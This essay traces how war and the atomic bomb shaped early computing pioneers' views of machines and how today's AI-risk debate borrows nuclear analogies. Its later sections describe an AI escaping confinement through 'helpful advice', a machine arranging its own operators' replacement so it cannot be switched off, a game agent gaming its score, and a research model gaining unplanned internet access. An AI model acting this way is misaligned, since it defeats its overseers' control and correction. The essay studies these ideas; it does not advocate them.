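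Allen Newell came closer to the bomb than any of the others. According to a memoir by Simon, Newell served after the war on a Navy ship that carried scientists to the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, where his job was to map the spread of radiation over the atoll. He came home enthusiastic about science. In 1976 he still described computers as a technology that could turn the world into an enchanted land.

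Simon, a political scientist by training, spent most of the war teaching in Chicago. He met Newell in 1952 at RAND, where Newell was studying how the crew of an air defence centre worked together. Newell's group used a calculating machine to print simulated radar maps for the crew to watch. Simon realised that a machine able to print a map could handle symbols of any kind, not only numbers. By 1956 he, Newell and Cliff Shaw had a program that proved theorems in logic. They took one of their central ideas from air defence work, as Engelbart had taken his picture of a computer screen from radar, but the work apparently did not make them afraid.

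Müller notes that in 1965, the year Good published his claim about human survival, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Simon drew a very different conclusion from Good. He complained that the "bogeyman of automation" used up worry that people should save for real problems, including population, poverty and "the Bomb". He feared nuclear war, as many educated Americans did, but saw no reason to fear machines or to expect them to save anyone.

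### Edward Fredkin's plans for peace

Fredkin came to computing through air defence. According to *Programmer of the Universe*, Wolfram's memoir of their forty-year friendship, Fredkin dropped out of Caltech, joined the Air Force in 1954 and became a fighter pilot. When asthma stopped him flying, he directed fighters towards bombers from the ground. In 1956 the Air Force sent him to Lincoln Laboratory to help test SAGE, but it was not ready, so he learned to program instead. He worked for Licklider, founded a company whose machines read radar film for the military, and in 1971 became director of Project MAC, the ARPA-funded computing laboratory at MIT.

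Several of Fredkin's schemes involved war. Wolfram mentions his "algorithmic plan" for preventing a third world war. In 1972 Fredkin organised a group that hoped to end the Vietnam War by getting citizens to threaten a run on the banks. The Defense Department was funding his laboratory at the time.

His most practical scheme was to send personal computers to the Soviet Union, where the state controlled even photocopiers. By his own account, he told the Reagan administration that the machines would break the Soviet government's hold on information. In 1984 he told an audience in the Kremlin that he wanted to make the world safer by balancing the technical abilities of East and West. That November the Soviet Academy of Sciences ordered 100 computers and said it hoped to buy 10,000 more. He eventually delivered at least some. He may have believed both arguments, but each suited its audience,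 and his company was selling the computers.

Fredkin was also afraid of AI itself. In the 1970s he told Pamela McCorduck, who was writing a history of the field, that people had many ways of destroying themselves, including thermonuclear war and new biological hazards. He thought survival was "possible but not probable" unless many people consciously worked at it. He expected AI to improve so quickly that the first laboratory to succeed might suddenly have enormous power, and he wanted an international laboratory to develop it. His account of the danger was much fuller than the one Good gave in 1965. Fredkin complained that he could not persuade anyone else in the field to worry as he did. He said some colleagues agreed with him but thought saying so would do harm.

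Other evidence about his fears is weaker. Fredkin bought a Caribbean island in 1970 and later told Wolfram he had assumed fallout from a nuclear war would not reach it. *Did the Universe Just Happen?* (Wright, 1988), a magazine profile based on long conversations with Fredkin, reports only that he had recently become a millionaire and saw the island in the classified advertisements.

The book review *In the Country of the Blind* (Keckler, 1988) repeated a rumour that Fredkin was the model for the reclusive computer expert who lives on an island in the 1983 film *WarGames*. Walter Parkes, one of the film's writers, told Wolfram that the model was the physicist Stephen Hawking.

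### Why the worried are a misleading sample

Suppose a field has 100 founders, 90 of whom did war work. If 9 of those 90 came to fear catastrophe, and so did 1 of the other 10, the rate is one in ten in both groups. But to a historian who studied only the 10 fearful founders, war work could look like a cause of the fear, because 9 of them had done it.

Few early computer scientists avoided military work or money, so it is hard to tell whether either shaped their fears. Dyson writes that it is "no coincidence" that the bomb and the computer appeared at the same time. This is reasonable as a claim about funding and the need for urgent calculations, but it does not explain why some people became afraid and others did not.

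Wiener and Shannon both worked on anti-aircraft prediction during the war, and Engelbart and Minsky both trained in Navy electronics. Of the five, only Newell measured radiation from atomic explosions. Their views still differed widely, so direct experience of the war or the bomb cannot have been enough to produce these fears, though it may have been one cause among several.

However, the others may have been afraid without saying so. People who lived on defence contracts had an obvious reason to be discreet. If Fredkin was right that some colleagues kept their worries to themselves, the fear was more common than the documents suggest.

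### Fears and motives older than Hiroshima

The fear of machines predates the Second World War. In 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that machines were evolving far faster than animals and would eventually rule over people, and he called for all of them to be destroyed. He developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon*, which Turing mentioned in 1951. Butler was at least half joking, but he had already described the main elements of Turing's prediction.

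H. G. Wells had written about the other fear before 1945. His novel *The World Set Free* (1914) describes a war fought with "atomic bombs" that leads to a world government. In 1920 he called history "a race between education and catastrophe". In *World Brain* (1938), he proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia that specialists would constantly revise. He hoped people everywhere would settle their conflicts more easily if they had the same reliable picture of the facts.

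Wells linked better access to knowledge with the prevention of war a year before Bush's 1939 draft, and readers later found the same link in Bush. The idea is older than Hiroshima, but it may still have been a response to war, because Wells was writing after one world war and expected another.

Bush and Licklider also had a more ordinary motive. Both complained at length about the labour of finding and preparing information, which explains what they wanted from machines without any reference to weapons. The Depression probably mattered too. Wiener warned in 1950 that unemployment caused by automatic factories would make the slump of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". Engelbart had grown up in that slump and been taught to want a steady job like the one he found so unsatisfying in December 1950.

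Politics shaped people's views of the bomb more clearly than their choice of work. McCarthy's parents were active communists. According to a story Fredkin told Wolfram, McCarthy planned to move to the Soviet Union until it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, and he later became a firm conservative who defended Reagan's missile programme against its critics. By his own account he had been interested in intelligent machines since 1949, and they remained his research goal as his politics changed.

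Dates and audiences can help separate these explanations. If an idea appears in a draft from before August 1945, Hiroshima did not cause it. If a researcher mentions defence only in applications to the Pentagon, the funder's interests are probably the reason. A private letter expressing the same worry would be much better evidence that the researcher actually held it. Wiener's letter of October 1945 is useful on both counts, because he wrote it within weeks of the bomb to a friend who could not fund him.

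The habit of giving one's career a grand origin in hindsight is harder to detect, because the person may be sincere. Fredkin is an unusually clear example. He believed that the universe was a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change according to one simple rule, and said he had been experimenting with such grids by 1961. Wright's profile puts this in the late 1950s. Wolfram accepted Fredkin's date in a book, but later read a paper Fredkin had written in 1969 and concluded that he had almost certainly not run any serious experiments by that year. Someone who can date the start of his favourite idea about ten years too early could also do so with a fear.

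### How historians connect the war and the machines

Three historians have written the best-known accounts of how war shaped this generation, and they disagree partly because they are explaining different things.

In his 1994 article "The Ontology of the Enemy", Peter Galison argued that the war shaped the concepts. Allied propaganda often portrayed the Japanese as less than human, and bomber crews saw their victims only as distant targets. Wiener faced a third kind of enemy, a calculating pilot so closely joined to his aircraft that Wiener could model the two mathematically as one machine. Galison argued that Wiener then applied this model to the Allied gunner, and eventually to human beings in general. The anti-aircraft work supports this argument well, but engineers had been building feedback controls for guns and ships for decades, as David Mindell showed in *Between Human and Machine*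 (2002), so the war cannot have been the only source of the idea.

Paul Edwards looked at institutions and language instead. In *The Closed World* (1996), he argued that Cold War planners came to see the whole world as a single system that computers could watch and control. His main example was SAGE, which probably could not have stopped a large Soviet attack but made central control of a nuclear war seem possible. On this view, computers reassured people as well as making them anxious, which may help explain why so many who built them were not frightened. The argument fits the ARPA laboratories of the 1960s better than the Dartmouth workshop, which a charity paid for.

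In his joint biography of von Neumann and Wiener, Steve Heims argued that the two men drew opposite conclusions from the same war, and he looked for the reason in their temperaments and values. Two lives are too few to show whether he was right, particularly as von Neumann had also lived through a communist revolution in Hungary as a boy.

In a later book on the cybernetics meetings of 1946 to 1953, Heims described a group that did hope science would help keep the peace. Triclot explains that many of the social scientists there belonged to the World Federation for Mental Health, whose members wanted to use psychology and related fields to ease political tensions. They thought cybernetics would help. Wiener told them it would not, arguing that observers of society are always part of what they observe and that the available statistics cover too short a time.

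Triclot also argues that politics helped separate AI from cybernetics in the mid-1950s. Wiener gave up computer science, where most of the funding was military, and worked on artificial limbs and other aids for disabled people, while the AI researchers accepted military funding. This is plausible as background, but McCarthy gave other reasons. He wrote in the 1980s that he chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to get away from cybernetics, because he thought its emphasis on feedback was mistaken. He also wanted to avoid having to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

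## What has the debate over AI risk taken from this history?

Writers on AI risk have borrowed Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and Wiener's warning about giving a machine the wrong purpose. In 2008 two of them argued over what Engelbart's laboratory showed about tools that improve themselves. Few of these writers repeat Good's claim that humanity needs an ultraintelligent machine to survive. Politicians and strategists have mainly compared AI with the bomb itself, and such comparisons were commonplace by 2026. The comparison helps explain why people build something they fear, but it is much less useful for working out how governments might control it.

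### Good without the survival sentence

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took up Good's argument at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon after. He quoted Good's passage on the intelligence explosion, including the proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to control it, but not the sentence about survival. He may not have meant anything by the omission, since the two passages are a couple of pages apart in Good's paper.

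Vinge thought Good had described the runaway correctly but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". He wrote that such a machine would no more be our tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He also doubted that anyone could safely confine one. If your masters shut you in a house and thought a million times more slowly than you, a year of your thinking would take about half a minute of their time, and you could easily work out "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. Good's machine could slip similar advice into its instructions for keeping it under control.

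The Singularity Institute, a small research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), dropped both Good's proviso and the survival sentence. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) began with Good's intelligence explosion and went straight on to its dangers. Instead of docility, the institute wanted "Friendly AI", a machine with benevolent motives that it would keep while rewriting itself. The paper used the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill if he knew it would make him want to kill people. A machine that wants to help people should likewise refuse to change that wish. This explains how good motives might last, but not how to install them.

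A milder form of the survival claim appears later in their paper, without Good's name. They thought an AI smarter than humans could help "avert long-term nuclear risks", and they doubted that governments could enforce a treaty restricting such an AI.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a general readership, quotes Good with the proviso but without the survival sentence. Bostrom also named the two kinds of danger that anyone weighing Good's gamble has to compare. A "state risk", such as nuclear war, builds up over the years, while people face a "step risk", such as building the machine, only once.

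Barrat complains that writers almost always leave out both of Good's sentences. He is right about the one on survival, but Vinge and Bostrom both kept the proviso in the other.

The survival claim turns up occasionally. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, collected several examples in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early writing. He quotes Julius Lukasiewicz, who wrote in 1974 that survival "may depend" on building an ultraintelligent machine early, or that the machine might make people redundant. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that humanity had little choice but to build intelligent machines, despite the threat they posed, because a deadly virus or an asteroid would arrive sooner or later. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) called the Singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic scenario on the horizon". Of the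 three, only Lukasiewicz was clearly echoing Good's sentence.

Muehlhauser also quotes a 1970 passage in which Good explained why people could not rely on switching the machine off. The machine could recommend its own operators, advise that they be well paid, and eventually replace them with robots. Writers on AI safety made much the same argument decades later. When a reader asked whether the timeline had been worth the trouble, Muehlhauser replied that he had seen a remote chance of finding a good idea that was new to him, but had not found one. By 2012, then, the field had either absorbed these early ideas or rediscovered them.

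### Wiener and the wrong purpose

Researchers have done more with Wiener's warning because it describes a fault they can study in ordinary programs. In 2016 a team at OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the team assumed a high score would mean a good race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same few targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished, yet it scored about 20 per cent more than human players. Wiener had imagined a military machine winning "a nominal victory on points" in much the same way.

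Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, based a research programme on Wiener's sentence. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which he wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, opens with Wiener's words about "the purpose put into the machine". Russell quoted them again in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Wiener had told people to get the purpose right but had not explained how. Russell proposed building machines that try to satisfy human preferences instead of pursuing a fixed purpose. Such a machine would start out unsure what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do.

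The same four researchers showed why an unsure machine might accept an off switch. Suppose a machine has a plan with a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of costing her 10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and switching itself off is worth 0. If it instead waits and lets the owner stop a bad plan, it gains 10 when the plan is good and loses nothing when it is bad, which is worth 6 on average. In general:

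value of waiting = average of max(U, 0)

Here U is what the plan is worth to the owner. If she always judges correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse than going ahead or the machine switching itself off, and it is better whenever the machine does not know whether U is positive.

But owners make mistakes, and if this one makes the wrong decision more than 40 per cent of the time, the machine does better by ignoring her. She also needs time to decide. Wiener's worst case was a machine that directs a nuclear war too quickly for anyone to interfere, and a government that bought such a machine for its speed would not want it to wait for permission. Russell's design addresses the problem of a badly chosen purpose, but not the pressure to give machines the decisions that people are too slow to make.

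### Engelbart as a test case

In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known theorist, began debating on a blog whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. MIRI collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson started with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools for making tools. It keeps its best inventions to itself and uses them to invent better ones, until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

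Of the people Hanson knew of, Engelbart had come closest to trying it, though Hanson acknowledged that Engelbart never talked of taking over the world. Engelbart led a skilled team that spent years using its tools to build better ones, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools do not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped much, because a useful tool depends on thousands of small insights from a large community of makers and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to advance quickly on its own if Engelbart's team could not.

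Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not help with the most important part of the work. Cutting and pasting saves typing, but the hard part of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments, which happens in the brain. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work was typing, an expected gain of 20 per cent would shrink to 2 per cent. Yudkowsky compared the tools to a compiler, a program that turns code into a form a machine can run. Running a better compiler on its own code can perhaps make it 50 per cent faster, but only once, because a faster compiler is no better at finding further improvements.

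He was thinking of a nuclear chain reaction, as Good and Turing had done before him. Suppose each improvement leads to k further improvements of the same size. One improvement then grows to:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k), if k is less than 1

If k is 0.2, the total levels off at 1.25, but if k is 1 or more, it keeps growing. Yudkowsky thought k was low for Engelbart because people had to do the inventing, and nearly all of them worked outside his team. If a team creates only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 per cent more productive speeds up that progress by half a per cent. An AI that could do the inventing itself would not have to wait for others, so its k might be much higher.

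This explains Engelbart's result well and makes it a poor test of what an AI could do, but it does not show that k would be above 1 for an AI. Yudkowsky later identified the key question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much intelligence a machine gains when it uses its existing intelligence to improve itself.

Since 2008, AI systems have begun to write much of the code that companies use to build the next AI systems, whereas Engelbart's staff had to write their own programs. Garton Ash (2026) reported in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* that experts in Silicon Valley expected an extraordinary take-off within a couple of years, once AI trains each successive model itself. Hanson's broader expectation, that rivals copy the leader when information leaks easily and so nobody gets far ahead, has held up better so far. Epoch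 AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in November 2026 that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly tied on its capabilities index.

### An AI Manhattan Project

The wartime bomb programme has become a model for people who want to develop AI faster. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025 the American Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites both as signs that the nuclear comparison is misdirecting policy.

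The bomb's history helps explain why people build what they fear. Garton Ash notes that Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, predicts an age of abundance but also sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that robots will murder everyone. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, looked for similar reasoning among the physicists. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls warned the British government that an atomic bomb would kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use one. But they added that Germany might be building one, and that the best reply would be to threaten to use the same weapon. Tallarita finds the same argument among AI developers, and concludes that if superintelligence is possible, someone will almost certainly build it.

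The physicists' story also shows that a race can outlast the reason for it. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned this, but almost everyone else stayed. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), an opinion article in Common Dreams, takes the Manhattan Project as evidence that scientists have considerable influence and so a deep moral responsibility, a lesson Berkeley would have liked. But Rotblat's departure did not delay the bomb, just as Wiener's refusal did not delay missiles.

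### Deterrence by sabotage

The most elaborate borrowing from nuclear strategy is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state racing towards superintelligence threatens every other state, because it could either lose control of the machine and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project by hacking it or, in the extreme, attacking its data centres. Since each state knows this, none should dare to race.

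They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the situation in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack can wait until it is sure the attack has happened, but one that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, based on a guess about how close the rival is.

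That is closer to the preventive war von Neumann favoured than to the later nuclear stalemate. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Bertrand Russell's proposal to strike the Soviet Union as an example of what fear of a rising rival can lead people to propose. They recommend clear warnings, openness about data centres, and building them far from cities. These measures would help, but Hendrycks and colleagues also list agreeing on thresholds for escalation among the problems that have no tidy technical solution.

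### Where the comparison breaks down

The American government ran the Manhattan Project and owned what it produced. Private companies are building the most advanced AI and selling it to the public, which nobody does with nuclear weapons. Gibbons compares their chief executives with the president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, because each can decide alone to release a powerful model. But she adds that the harm from a release comes later, when other people misuse the model.

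Software is also easy to copy. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats AI chips as the new uranium, which is partly right because training the largest models takes enormous numbers of chips that very few factories can make. But every atomic bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, whereas a finished AI model is a file. As *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out, models spread easily once a developer releases their weights, the numbers set during training. Controls on chips can slow the next model and limit how many copies people run, but they cannot recall a model that is already public.

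*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz lists further differences between AI and nuclear weapons, including that AI has uses throughout the economy and is hard for outsiders to detect. She still thinks the comparison is worth making, because even policies that failed for the bomb, or would fail for AI, can be instructive. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. One study in her review concludes that the Soviet Union refused because the plan seemed designed to preserve the American lead, and infers that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage.

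This is a sensible use of history, though some people choose the nuclear comparison for other reasons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that no historical analogy fits AI perfectly, and that it uses this one partly because AI researchers already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence. Those intuitions make the argument easier to follow without making it more likely to be right.

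### Proposals for a ban

Vinge agreed with von Neumann that bans were hopeless. He argued that automation gives such a large advantage in business and war that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Some who once shared this view have changed their minds. Yudkowsky doubted in 2010 that a restrictive treaty would work, but in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares called for a worldwide halt. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement demanding a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

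In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. *Reason* magazine objected in November that this would criminalise today's AI. Von Neumann would have recognised this problem, though a legislature can narrow a definition that is too broad.

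Supporters of a ban also have no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima, which the arms controllers of 1945 could point to. Hatz cites a study by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who found that governments took radical proposals seriously between 1944 and 1951 because the bomb's effects were so spectacular and people sensed an international crisis. AI's critics have to persuade governments with forecasts and smaller accidents, and von Neumann expected people to accept a ban only after the disaster had happened.

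### Good's forecast and the events of 2026

In 1998 Good wrote that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Events in the autumn of 2026 provide some evidence about whether competitors can hold back.

OpenAI paused training twice. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

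These pauses show that a leading company can stop for safety reasons without waiting for its rivals. But they were short, and OpenAI resumed work after each one, so they are poor evidence that it would stop for a year or that anyone else would stop with it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. As Hendrycks and colleagues had predicted, voluntary pauses did not end the race.

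Good blamed competition between countries, but OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, so an American law could slow them both. It would have less control over the Chinese company Moonshot, which released its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 23 October. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test. On 4 November it made the weights public, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the model whatever Moonshot or its government decides later.
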